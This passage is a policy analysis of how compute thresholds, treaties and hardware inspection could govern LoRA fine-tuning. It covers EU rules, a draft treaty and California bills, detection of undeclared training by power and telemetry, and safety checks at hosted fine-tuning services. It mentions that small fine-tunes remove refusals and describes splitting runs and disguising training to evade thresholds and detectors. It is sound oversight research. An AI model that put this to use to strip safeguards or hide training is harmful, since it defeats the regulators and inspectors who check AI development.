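The Commission gives several reasons for setting the threshold so high. EU product guidance treats a product as new only after "important changes or overhauls", so most modifications shouldn't create a new provider. A modification of this size has probably used a great deal of data, which justifies requiring a copyright policy and data summary. It has probably also changed the model enough that regulators and companies building on it need new documentation. For models with systemic risk, the Commission adds that the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects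 of such a large modification. It accepts that few modifications may qualify at present and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

The argument for exempting small fine-tuning runs is good for duties about documents and data, which would be a poor use of a small company's time after a two-hour run. It is weaker for safety. If large modifications count because the original provider can't foresee their effects, the same reason can apply to small ones. A few dozen training examples can remove a model's refusals, and researchers still can't reliably predict when a narrow fine-tune will cause broad misalignment.

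The Commission made the threshold relative because training on a given amount of data takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed number would therefore let people modify small models more heavily than large ones. That argument supports a threshold that rises with the number of parameters, but a threshold based on the original training compute also rises with the number of training tokens. If another developer had trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.5 trillion tokens, its threshold would be ten times lower than the example model's, although any given fine-tune would take the same compute on both. In practice, the result depends on how much data the modifier used compared with the original developer.

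### When the modifier does not know the original figure

Many developers don't publish their training compute. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

The example model is in the second group, so its threshold would fall about 60-fold, from 2.1 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The adapter run would still be 12,000 times too small to reach it. The fallback shouldn't apply here anyway, because anyone who knows the number of parameters and training tokens can estimate the original compute with one multiplication.

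The fallback is nearly always lower than a third of the base model's actual training compute, since most general-purpose models used more than 10^23 FLOP. This gives modifiers a reason to find out the real figure. If they can't, the fallback threshold is, oddly, 100 times higher for base models that pose systemic risk, so a run of 10^23 FLOP would make someone a provider only if the base model posed no such risk.

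The Commission also narrowed who has to apply the test. The AI Office, which supervises these models, proposed in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) that a developer's own later training could create a distinct model. It proposed fixed thresholds of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for the general duties and 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the systemic-risk duties. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, notes that under the final guidelines the original provider's later training never creates a new model. The same adapter run can therefore be a modification when a customer does it and a routine update when the developer does. With a fine-tuning service, where both are involved, the Commission says that control of the weights may be an important factor.

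### Fixed limits in the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues use absolute limits. They would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23, and would require monitoring above 10^22. Any training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training, so the 10^23 limit would apply to every fine-tune of the example model.

The separate post-training limit exists because an estimated 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and the weights of many are public. Under the general limit, a developer could add almost 10^24 FLOP to the example model, or 16% of its original compute. The post-training limit reduces that to 1.6%.

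A developer whose run crossed the monitoring threshold would have to submit all the training code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Scher and colleagues chose 10^22 partly so that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident, since a run of that size would take sixteen H100 chips about a week. The example run is about 3,600 times smaller and would reach the threshold only after about 36 billion tokens.

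MIRI, the institute behind the draft, explains in a separate post that it set the limits cautiously because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous capability requires. It also cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls about threefold each year, and thinks the recent trend is faster. At a threefold rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP three years from now would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP today. The estimate may not apply to fine-tuning, but it is a good reason to let someone lower a fixed limit quickly. Under the draft, the technical director could do so immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would need approval within 30 days.

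### Limits on the total

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have combined an absolute limit with a condition on the base model. Pistillo and Villalobos explain that a fine-tuned model would have become a covered model in its own right only if the base model was already covered, meaning that training the base model had used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. The fine-tuning itself would also have had to use at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million.

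The example model's base is 16 times too small for this test. On a larger base, the same run would still use about 11 million times less compute than the limit, and it would cost about $8 at the $4 per chip-hour that Maiwald and colleagues use. At that price, 3 × 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly $85 million, so the cost condition would have mattered only after computing became about eight times cheaper.

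The bill left a gap below 10^26 FLOP. A developer could start with a model at 10^25 FLOP and fine-tune it heavily without the new compute counting towards the limit, a loophole that Pistillo and Villalobos also saw in the American executive order. A cumulative threshold closes this gap by adding fine-tuning compute to the total. The recitals to the AI Act include fine-tuning in the total that the EU compares with 10^25 FLOP. SB 53, California's later law on frontier models, also includes fine-tuning in its threshold of 10^26 FLOP, as a commenter on MIRI's post points out.

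Almost all of an adapter's cumulative total comes from the base model. If the base model were just below the limit, an $8 run could push it over, and if it were already above, every customer-service adapter trained on it would be above too. A drafter who uses a cumulative threshold therefore needs a separate rule for which modifiers of a model take on duties.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose one way to leave out trivial additions. They would count fine-tuning towards the total only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They derive the figure from a published scaling law in which a model's prediction error falls with compute raised to the power 0.15. They take a 2% improvement as the smallest that can reliably be told apart from chance, and the compute needed for it is

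0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4% more than before, which they round up. This is a more principled number than a third, for which the Commission offers no calculation. But it measures general improvement from more training of the ordinary kind. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved performance on particular tasks with 0.1 to 1% of the original compute.

### The example under each rule

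| Rule | Line for the example model | Multiple of the example run | Tokens needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, original compute known | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 750,000 | 7.5 trillion |
| European Commission, original compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | 12,000 | 120 billion |
| Scher and colleagues, monitoring | 10^22 | 3,600 | 36 billion |
| Scher and colleagues, post-training ban | 10^23 | 36,000 | 360 billion |
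| Pistillo and Villalobos, 15% | 9.5 × 10^23 | 340,000 | 3.4 trillion |
| SB 1047 | None, because the base is too small | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| SB 53 | 9.4 × 10^25 on top of the base | 33 million | 330 trillion |

A supervised run with this adapter would probably stop being useful long before it reached any of these thresholds. At an estimated capacity of 2 bits per parameter, the adapter would be full after about 400 million tokens. Training on that many tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, less than one-eightieth of the monitoring threshold. To make good use of 10^22 FLOP, the developer would need an adapter with a rank above 1,000.

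Reinforcement learning, by contrast, uses a lot of compute to supply very little information. Suppose a developer trained the example adapter on 5.3 million attempts, the number used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, at 10,000 tokens each. Training would take about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, not counting the compute used to generate the attempts, yet the adapter could hold many times more information than the training supplied. The draft treaty's monitoring threshold could therefore catch an adapter run that turns a general model into a specialist in reasoning, while missing every ordinary supervised run.

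### Splitting a run

A developer might avoid a threshold by dividing one large run into several small ones. The draft treaty's definition of a training run doesn't make clear when one run ends and the next begins. Scher and colleagues would allow up to sixteen H100s outside monitored facilities. With those chips, a developer could finish a run just under 10^22 FLOP about once a week and train the same model for a year. The total would be about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, five times the post-training limit, and no single run would have needed permission.

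The rules forbid owners to move unmonitored chips between sites to defeat monitoring, but that provision is about hardware. A tribunal could still treat a series of fine-tuning runs as one run, since the definition of training includes iterative self-play and curriculum training, which both proceed in stages. It would be safer to state in the rules that such a series counts as one run.

The European criterion has a similar weakness. The Commission compares "the modification" with "the original model" and gives no method for adding up several modifications. If each new version counted as the original for the next round, two rounds of fine-tuning, each using 30% of the compute of the model it started from, would take the example model from 6.3 × 10^24 to about 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP. That would put the model past the threshold for systemic risk, although neither round would have exceeded the one-third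 criterion. Measured against the first model, the second round would be 39% and would exceed it.

Splitting the work between companies is harder to deal with. According to Hacker and Holweg, the consultation draft would also have made a modifier responsible for systemic risk if the combined compute first crossed 10^25 FLOP. They supported this because it would have kept developers from avoiding the duties by spreading development over several actors. The Commission's final criterion for modifiers leaves this rule out. The gap is narrow for a single modification, since only a base model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP can cross 10^25 when a modification adds less than a third of its compute. The example model can't, because a third more would bring it to only 8.4 × 10^24.

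A rule that only follows a chain of successive adapters would also miss adapters that people train separately and then load or average together. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning "in one instance or in the aggregate", which points in the right direction but leaves open whose runs to add. A drafter could settle this with a definition such as:

> The compute of a modification is all the compute that anyone has used, across all runs, to train the modified model's parameters since the original provider released the original model.

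This covers successive runs, merged adapters and adapters loaded together. It would rarely cause problems for honest users, because even monthly runs the size of the example add up to little.

Under a cumulative threshold, a modifier would have to know how much compute other people had used, and an adapter file doesn't contain that information. Someone who downloaded a heavily trained adapter and ran a few more steps could also exceed the threshold because of compute a stranger had used. The drafter could limit the duties to people who coordinated the runs or contributed a substantial share of the total compute, and let others rely on whatever figure the adapter's maker published.

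### Why a much lower line does not help

A legislator could instead lower the threshold until it covers small runs. It would have to be below 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP to include the example run, which would take one H100 about two hours at 40% of its peak speed. It would have to be below about 9 × 10^15 FLOP, or 23 seconds on the same chip, to include one pass through the 64 harmful examples that removed a 70-billion-parameter model's refusals.

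Such a rule would apply to almost everyone who fine-tunes a large model. Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama models on one public platform at the end of 2024, and they argue that fine-tuning is too common for regulators to track in full. Developers would have to declare nearly all of those versions, and the declarations wouldn't identify the few that were dangerous.

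It would also be very hard to enforce against anyone unwilling to comply. Koopmanschap and Barten find that as the threshold falls, the search for hidden chips is the first part of a treaty to fail. Satellites can reliably find sites with about 10,000 H100s or more, and a site of that size could perform 10^22 operations in less than an hour. A hundred chips could do the same in about three days and would not stand out in satellite images. A commenter on MIRI's post calls even a limit of 10^20 FLOP very impractical to enforce, and the example run is 36 times smaller than that.

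### Adding a test of risk

The AI Act already has a test that doesn't depend on compute, though it applies to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and not to general-purpose models as such. A change to a high-risk system is a substantial modification if the provider didn't plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. Adding an adapter of any size could meet this test.

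*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the European regulation think tank CERRE, describes a retailer that buys a system for screening job applicants. If the retailer feeds it attendance records and performance reviews and starts using it for internal promotions, that is likely to be a substantial modification. If it only retrains the system on the latest year of applications, the answer is much less clear. CERRE also notes that the test for substantial modification compares a system with an assessed starting point, which general-purpose systems don't have. Companies have some time to work this out, because amendments that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 postpone the Act's high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028.

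Hacker and Holweg would bring a similar idea into the rules for general-purpose models. They keep the one-third compute threshold and add their consequence scan, an assessment of how likely a modification is to cause harm, how serious the harm would be and how easily someone would notice it. Meeting either test is enough to make the modifier a provider. They defend such a high compute threshold only if the scan always accompanies it.

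The result of the scan depends on the training data. If the example adapter was trained on well-kept records of industrial machinery, the scan would normally find nothing of concern. If it was trained on news reports about named people, the model might start to generate text accusing them of crimes, and Hacker and Holweg would treat the modification as substantial. In their view, a significant increase in any relevant risk would trigger the general duties, but the duties to test for and reduce systemic risk would apply only if systemic risk changed.

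The best argument against a pure compute test is about responsibility. Suppose someone uses little compute to fine-tune a model with systemic risk on hate speech. The original provider didn't make the change and may not know about it, and the test doesn't count the modifier as a provider, so nobody has to assess the new model.

A scan of only the dataset and its purpose would miss some of the damage, because training on harmless data can weaken refusals and narrow data can cause misbehaviour on unrelated subjects. Hacker and Holweg know this, and reject the idea that a small dataset makes a modification insubstantial. But they also reject full testing of every fine-tune as too heavy a burden for small companies. Tests like those in the earlier sections need little compute, so the scan is less necessary as a compromise than it looks, although running and interpreting the tests takes some skill.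 A malicious modifier would skip the scan, so it mainly improves the conduct of people who intend to comply.

The legal basis is uncertain too. The Act's provision on substantial modification covers high-risk systems, and Hacker and Holweg extend it to general-purpose models by analogy. The Commission has kept compute as its only indicative criterion, so a modifier who follows the guidelines today does not have to do this kind of risk assessment.

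### Measuring the change in behaviour

A regulator could also measure how different the modified model is from the original. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes two ways to do this. Neither depends on whether the modifier used LoRA, how much compute the run took or how many runs there were.

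Their preferred method gives the original and modified models a capability level in each of four cognitive domains and adds up the differences:

d = |difference in domain 1| + … + |difference in domain 4|

They chose this sum because it handles successive changes well. If one fine-tune raises a model by 3 points in one domain and a second raises it by 4 points in another, the distances are 3 and 4, and the distance from the original to the final model is 7. A measure that took only the largest difference would give 4 for the final model and miss the 3-point change. A regulator who always compares the latest version with the original also doesn't need to know how the developer divided the work into fine-tuning runs.

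The other method compares the two models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. The score is 1 if they always agree, 0 if they agree only as often as two independent models of the same accuracy would, and −1 if they completely disagree. This method can detect a narrow change that doesn't affect overall capability levels, but the result depends heavily on which questions the assessor picks.

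Capability levels look like the wrong basis for a threshold for small adapters. Lermen and colleagues found that removing a model's refusals can leave its general knowledge intact, so a capability profile might show almost no change. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability levels because general-purpose models are defined by the breadth of what they can do. An adapter rule would most need the profile to cover propensities, meaning what a model tends to do, an extension they suggest but leave for later work.

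Behavioural tests are also possible only after training. That is acceptable for a rule about documentation or release, but not for a treaty meant to stop anyone from creating a dangerous model.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe how a regulator could look for a substitute that is easier to measure. Researchers would take one method at a time, such as supervised LoRA, vary the compute, data and size of the update across several models, and measure the resulting change in behaviour. If one of those quantities predicted the change well, the regulator could base a threshold on it. Given the earlier evidence, compute is unlikely to predict changes in refusals well.

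Behavioural measures could still improve Hacker and Holweg's test by replacing part of the modifier's own judgement. The modifier would run a fixed set of refusal and dangerous-skill tests on the original and adapted models. If the results differed by more than a published figure, the modifier would take on a provider's duties, however much compute it had used. Pacchiardi and colleagues decline to choose that figure because they consider it a policy decision and say they lack data on how many modified models each possible threshold would cover.

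## Checking chips for undeclared adapter training

A modifier can escape any threshold, whether it measures compute or behaviour, by not reporting a run, unless an inspector can find the run on the hardware. A data centre might declare that its chips only run finished models. For Scher and colleagues, the first step in monitoring chips is to distinguish such work from training, and they would at first give inspectors continuous physical access. Most research on verification, however, concerns much larger runs than adapter training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods only for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. A thousand chips supply about 1.4 million chip-hours in two months, while the example adapter takes two chip-hours.

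### The signs that remain with LoRA

In ordinary large-scale training, chips do backward passes as well as forward ones, hold the optimiser's running averages in memory, and exchange gradients with each other at every update. LoRA shrinks most of these signs. For the example model with 16-bit weights, the figures are roughly:

| | Running the model | LoRA training | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
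| Arithmetic per token | 140 billion FLOP | 281 billion | 420 billion |
| Memory for weights, gradients and optimiser | 140 gigabytes | 143 gigabytes | 1.1 terabytes |
| Gradients that each copy of the model shares per update | None | 0.4 gigabytes | 140 gigabytes |
| Numbers rewritten per update | None | 207 million | 70 billion |

The memory figures leave out temporary results, which take up space in all three cases. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so full fine-tuning needs at least 14 H100s, while two can hold what LoRA needs. Thinking Machines Lab reports that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model, and that LoRA needs a layout only slightly larger than running it does. An inspector therefore can't use a cluster's small size to rule out adapter training.

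Limits on traffic between chips don't help much either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers letting a group of, say, 128 chips communicate freely with each other while giving the group an outside connection that can carry text but not gradients. This could stop a group from joining a huge training run, but the whole example run fits inside one group.

Training an adapter still requires a backward pass. According to *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a paper on auditing fine-tuning, LoRA also produces the same volume of intermediate results as full fine-tuning. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that energy use will always reveal training, because training on a token takes three times as much energy as running the model on it. With LoRA the ratio is closer to two, because the software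 skips the gradients for the frozen weights. An inspector can use either ratio only if they know how many tokens the chips processed.

### How much chip time a run takes

The example run takes two chip-hours if an H100 works at 40% of its peak speed. A data centre with 10,000 H100s supplies 240,000 chip-hours a day, and this run would use less than 0.001% of them.

The draft treaty leaves groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) gives the current definition, which allows 15,840 trillion FLOP per second in total, or 990 trillion per H100. In April 2026 MIRI added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes to make it harder to spread one large run over many small sites. An adapter run on the example model needs only a fraction of that memory.

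| Run on the example model | FLOP | One H100 | Sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through 64 harmful examples | 9 × 10^15 | 23 seconds | Under 2 seconds |
| The example adapter | 2.8 × 10^18 | 2 hours | 7 minutes |
| The same adapter on 300 million tokens | 8.4 × 10^19 | 2.5 days | 4 hours |
| The draft treaty's monitoring threshold | 10^22 | 10 months | 18 days |
| Reinforcement learning on 5.3 million attempts, without generating them | 1.5 × 10^22 | 14 months | 27 days |
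| Pretraining with merged adapters | 4.2 × 10^24 | Over 300 years | 21 years |

These times are based on 40% utilisation throughout and don't account for memory. The earlier figure of about a week for 10^22 FLOP on 16 chips requires the chips to run at roughly their full 16-bit speed.

### Recognising training from telemetry and power

The best-tested check is to classify a chip's work from its physical behaviour. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine built-in readings, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their 1,404 runs included 42 of ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. The classifier told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but it wrongly flagged about 3% of the samples that contained no training. They also tested it on deliberately disguised training. When the classifier was trained without examples of the disguise being tested, adapter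 training was the only type it caught less than half the time (43%). It caught every case of adapter training once some examples of that disguise were included.

These results assume that the readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari say a working system would need a tamper-resistant way to read the chip, signed transmissions and protected monitoring software.

An external sensor doesn't depend on the chip's own readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. The recordings covered 17 language models of 4 to 21 billion parameters, with equal numbers for LoRA and full fine-tuning. Their workload classifier was 97% accurate on models it had not seen.

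The clearest sign of training was the optimiser update, a brief dip in power while the chip rewrites the trained numbers. LoRA rewrites few numbers, so its dip is shorter, and disguised adapter training was again the hardest kind to detect. Adding a rule based on the dip raised detection from 48–88%, depending on the model, to at least 98%.

Every training recording in that study contained a complete update, but inspectors can't count on that. If each update in the example run used 64 examples of 1,000 tokens, the run would make about 156 updates. Over 15 minutes on eight chips, that is about one every six seconds, so some five-second recordings would contain no update and inspectors would need longer ones.

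Serving a model to users can also look like training. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded models reading prompts but not generating answers, and even their prompt recordings may cover too narrow a range. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on a different model. One labelled every recording of that model reading prompts as training, and the other did so for 2.4% of them.

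In Kimpson's own method, the inspector records the chip doing its declared work, and software then flags anything that doesn't resemble those recordings. On one H200 running a 168-million-parameter model, the check flagged at least 99.9% of the samples that contained training, including LoRA training. It also found all 188 training episodes placed in a day of ordinary service, typically within three seconds.

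An alarm from this check means only that the chip did something undeclared. The check was in alarm almost constantly during non-AI calculations, and it also flagged a run that performed every training step but discarded all the updates. That run changed no weights, so it wouldn't count as training under a weight-update definition. An alarm is therefore a reason to ask for logs, but it can't establish a violation by itself.

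Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings of declared work and spread them over several days. A monitor using recordings from a single session flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Kimpson also recommends testing the monitor afterwards with known training runs, since a monitor that flags nothing may not be working. The recordings must cover every kind of work the operator declares, so a company that serves many models and customer adapters would have far more to record than Kimpson did.

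False alarms are the larger obstacle for small runs. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate from, but even a rate a hundred times lower would produce about 270 a day for inspectors to investigate. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that lowering the compute threshold makes enforcement more expensive but doesn't fundamentally undermine monitoring of declared chips, because inspectors watch each chip individually. The detection tests give that view some support, but enforcement could become prohibitively expensive well before the threshold was low enough to cover single adapter runs.

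A power meter for a whole facility would be cheaper but would miss adapter training by design. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that looks for the regular rise and fall in power when many chips train in step. In simulations with no attempt at disguise, the method detected at least 96% of large runs. It treats small fine-tuning runs as background. The simulated data centre includes four of these small runs, which share 5% of the peak AI power, whether or not the operator is breaking the rules.

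Classifying workloads as training or inference may also get harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that classification works only while the two have distinct signatures. Reinforcement learning already combines training and inference.

### Re-running steps of a declared fine-tune

If an operator declares an adapter run, an inspector can check the declaration by repeating part of the training. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes how to do this for LoRA when one company fine-tunes a model for another. The company doing the training seals records of the run as it goes. An auditor later picks some steps to check. For each one, the auditor restores the training software to its state before that step, repeats the step on the same data and compares the result with the record. The saved state consists of the matrices A and B, the optimiser's two running averages, the random number generator's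 state, the learning-rate schedule and counters, and the position in the dataset.

This check takes far fewer resources with adapters. With 32-bit numbers, each saved state of the example adapter takes about 2.5 gigabytes, compared with 840 gigabytes for full fine-tuning of the same model. Repeating one of the 156 steps would take an H100 about 45 seconds at 40% utilisation. If 16 of the steps were false, an auditor who repeated 20 at random would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one, using 15 minutes of chip time. Passing this check would be good evidence for the number of tokens processed, which is the hardest entry in the compute record to verify.

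*Trusting What You Cannot See* presents AFTUNE, a verification system that gives LoRA the same guarantees as full fine-tuning and stores the frozen base only once. Replaying a training run normally requires the auditor to see the model and the training data. *VeriLoRA* (2025) avoids this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the operator prove it computed the updates correctly on the stated data without revealing that data. Rival states that wanted to replay each other's training would need a data centre that both trusted, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order".

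Replay can expose a false declaration, such as a run on a billion tokens reported as 10 million tokens, but it can't expose an undeclared run, which has no sealed records to replay.

### Re-running answers against the declared weights

Inspectors can instead check the model the chips are serving. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, recompute a model's answers on a trusted copy with the same random seed and measure how far the two sets of tokens differ. The method allows for small numerical differences between runs of the same model. It could detect with near-perfect accuracy, from 300 tokens of output, whether an operator had rounded the weights to 4 bits.

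The same comparison could reveal that a service was running an undeclared adapter, but adapters may be harder to detect than rounding. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that LoRA was much harder for an outsider to detect than full fine-tuning for the same number of steps. After 256 steps, LoRA had moved the weights about as far as full fine-tuning had in one. An inspector who holds the declared weights and the random seed has a stronger test than an outsider, so may have less difficulty detecting LoRA.

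Matching answers show that the declared model produced them, but not what else the chips did that day. Comparing answers can't detect the training of an adapter that nobody has put into service, because that adapter doesn't affect any answers.

### Proposals that still need building

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) outlines chips that could verifiably report how much compute they had used. Baker and colleagues describe how inspectors could use such totals. They would re-run a sample of the declared work, estimate the site's total activity from power sensors, and check whether enough unexplained computation remained for a violation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on the undeclared computation consistent with a power trace, and Kimpson notes that the limit tightens sharply once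 inspectors can re-run the declared work. However, to expose the example run at a 10,000-chip site, inspectors would have to account for each day's computation to within one part in 120,000, whereas the European Commission allows a 30% margin when counting the compute of a declared run.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would capture all traffic between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. Inspectors could use this independent record, instead of the operator's own logs, to choose which answers to re-run.

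*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also describes a secure processor beside each chip that saves snapshots of the chip's memory, which would be the most direct check on weight changes. For LoRA, the processor would have to examine the adapter matrices A and B. Loading a customer's adapter writes these matrices once, while training changes them slightly at every update. Snapshots could therefore distinguish training from loading, even though both write new values to memory. They would also track the weight changes covered by the rule's definition more closely than power readings do.

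### Which runs an inspector could catch

Verification has a good chance of catching adapter runs near or above 10^22 FLOP on monitored chips, including long reinforcement learning runs and pretraining through merged adapters. Such runs occupy 16 chips for weeks or a larger cluster for hours, so there are many chances to detect them. Rahman and Tajdari also detected at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips, though their largest setup was a single machine with eight chips.

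A single run like the example might set off an alarm on a chip that already has its own sensor. The inspector would then know that something undeclared had happened for a few minutes or hours, and could ask for an explanation. This may be enough to discourage a company that has promised to do no training at a site, but it is too weak to support a treaty limit on individual adapters. Whistleblowers and interviews, which Baker and colleagues consider closer to ready for use than the technical methods, are also less likely to help with a job that one person can finish in an afternoon.

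The draft treaty deliberately excludes adapter training on small unmonitored clusters from inspection. O'Gara and colleagues think it is both more feasible and more desirable to concentrate on large developers than on start-ups and academics. Power and telemetry checks also cannot show what an adapter learned, so finding dangerous fine-tunes requires someone who can see the training data or test the resulting model.

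## Supervising fine-tuning on the developer's own servers

Unlike a chip inspector, a company that runs a fine-tuning service receives the customer's training data, trains the adapter on its own servers, and can test the tuned model before anyone else uses it. Customers who dislike these checks can do the same training elsewhere if the base weights are open, but they have no other way to fine-tune a model whose weights are closed.

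### Services in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform on a schedule given in *Deprecations*, its list of products it is retiring. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start. Since 2 July, OpenAI has refused new jobs from organisations that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start jobs until 6 January 2027. In June, OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide listed GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions as the three models customers could tune. OpenAI scheduled the nano version's retirement for 23 October. According to Tessl, a software company, OpenAI told developers that its newest models need less fine-tuning.

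Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, has continued to let customers fine-tune some older ones. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026), a Microsoft employee who posts as davevoutila said that current customers could continue training those two models on Microsoft's Foundry platform. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, Foundry uses LoRA. These models' weights are closed, so the tuned versions run only on the host's servers.

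Tinker, from Thinking Machines Lab, has grown over the same period. It began as a private test in October 2025 and opened to everyone that December. The company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes models from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Most are open-weight models from other developers, such as Qwen and DeepSeek, but they also include the company's own Inkling. Tinker trains only with LoRA, and the default rank is 32, according to the company's *LoRA Primer*. At that rank, the adapter for the 70-billion-parameter example model would have about 414 million parameters, twice as many as the adapter in the example.

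Tinker's customers can usually download what they have trained. One exception was a 594-billion-parameter model described in Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). Customers could tune it from 5 November but could not download the results until the company published the base weights, which it planned to do the following week, after external safety tests.

### One job from sign-up to withdrawal

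To train the example adapter on Tinker, a company's staff would first create accounts. Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use*, dated January 2026, require customers to give accurate account details and declare that they are not under sanctions, but don't require them to prove their identity. This could be a problem for a rule that adds up all of a modifier's runs, because the host would have to know which accounts belong to the same person.

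OpenAI's customers upload a complete dataset before training starts, so the host can screen all of it in advance. In 2025, Microsoft described a similar process for its Azure service. Software checked the data during import, and the job failed if harmful content exceeded a set severity. The customer then received a message listing the categories of harm and was not charged.

Screening is harder on Tinker because customers write their own training loop, the program that decides what happens at each step. According to Thinking Machines' *Tinker* documentation, this program runs on the customer's computer and calls a few functions on the company's servers. One computes gradients from the data and loss function that the customer sends, one updates the adapter, one generates text, and others save or load the results. The company may therefore receive the data in portions during training and have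 no complete dataset to screen beforehand.

The host can also infer less from the text when the customer chooses the loss function, which determines what the model learns from that text. In reinforcement learning, the customer's code scores the model's answers. The host can see the answers and perhaps the scores, but not necessarily the scoring rule.

The same design makes compute easy to count. The host knows the sizes of the base model and adapter, and every training token passes through its servers, so it can calculate the LoRA count directly. Each adapter update is a separate call to those servers. Under a weight-update definition, these calls are the regulated event, and the host can record the time of each one. Text generation uses a different function, so the host can report sampling compute separately.

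Checking that count against chip time may be harder. SiliconANGLE (2025) notes that teams customising the same model on Tinker can share one copy of its core parameters. If their jobs also share chips, an inspector may only be able to compare compute with chip time for the whole group.

After training, Microsoft's 2025 process tested the tuned model for harmful responses before the customer could deploy it. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks* guide, the company runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models. In a forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a model had failed OpenAI's tests although an earlier one, tuned on the same dataset with the same settings, had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. In another thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer complained that OpenAI had rejected harmless data as unsafe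 without saying what triggered the block. These individual complaints don't show how often such errors happen, but they are a good reason for hosts to record which version of a test they used.

Tinker customers can generate text from the model after any update, so there is no clear point between training and use at which to require a test. A regulator could instead require the test before a customer downloads the adapter or offers the model to other people.

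While the host serves the model, it can act against one user without withdrawing the adapter. For example, OpenAI lets its business customers assign a code to each of their users. If monitoring suggests abuse by one of them, OpenAI may delay that user's responses while it runs more checks, or block the user's access.

The host can also withdraw the whole model. Thinking Machines may suspend a customer immediately for breaking its usage policy or creating a security risk. Departing customers normally have 30 days to export their data and any downloadable weights, unless the company ends the contract because of a breach. Retiring a base model also disables every adapter trained on it. For example, OpenAI planned to withdraw tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 by 23 October 2026.

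### What an outside verifier could check

An outside verifier could check much of this process without seeing the customer's data. The table shows what a host could record and how someone could test those records.

| Step | What the host can record | Check without customer data |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Account details, payment and sanctions declaration | Open test accounts with false details and see whether the host notices |
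| Upload | Time, size and hash of each file or batch | Confirm that the recorded hashes have not changed since the job |
| Screening | Filter version and result | Submit the verifier's own test files |
| Training | Base model, rank, tokens and updates | Recalculate the FLOP and compare totals with chip logs |
| Safety tests | Test version, and scores before and after | Have the host run a fixed set of prompts under supervision |
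| Storage | Hash and size of each saved adapter | Match the hash with that of the tested adapter |
| Serving | Which adapter ran and when | Send test prompts and confirm which adapter answered |
| Withdrawal | Time of the block and any earlier downloads | Try to use the adapter and inspect the download log |

The verifier should see scores from the safety tests rather than full answers, because adapters can memorise training data and even answers to standard prompts might reveal it.

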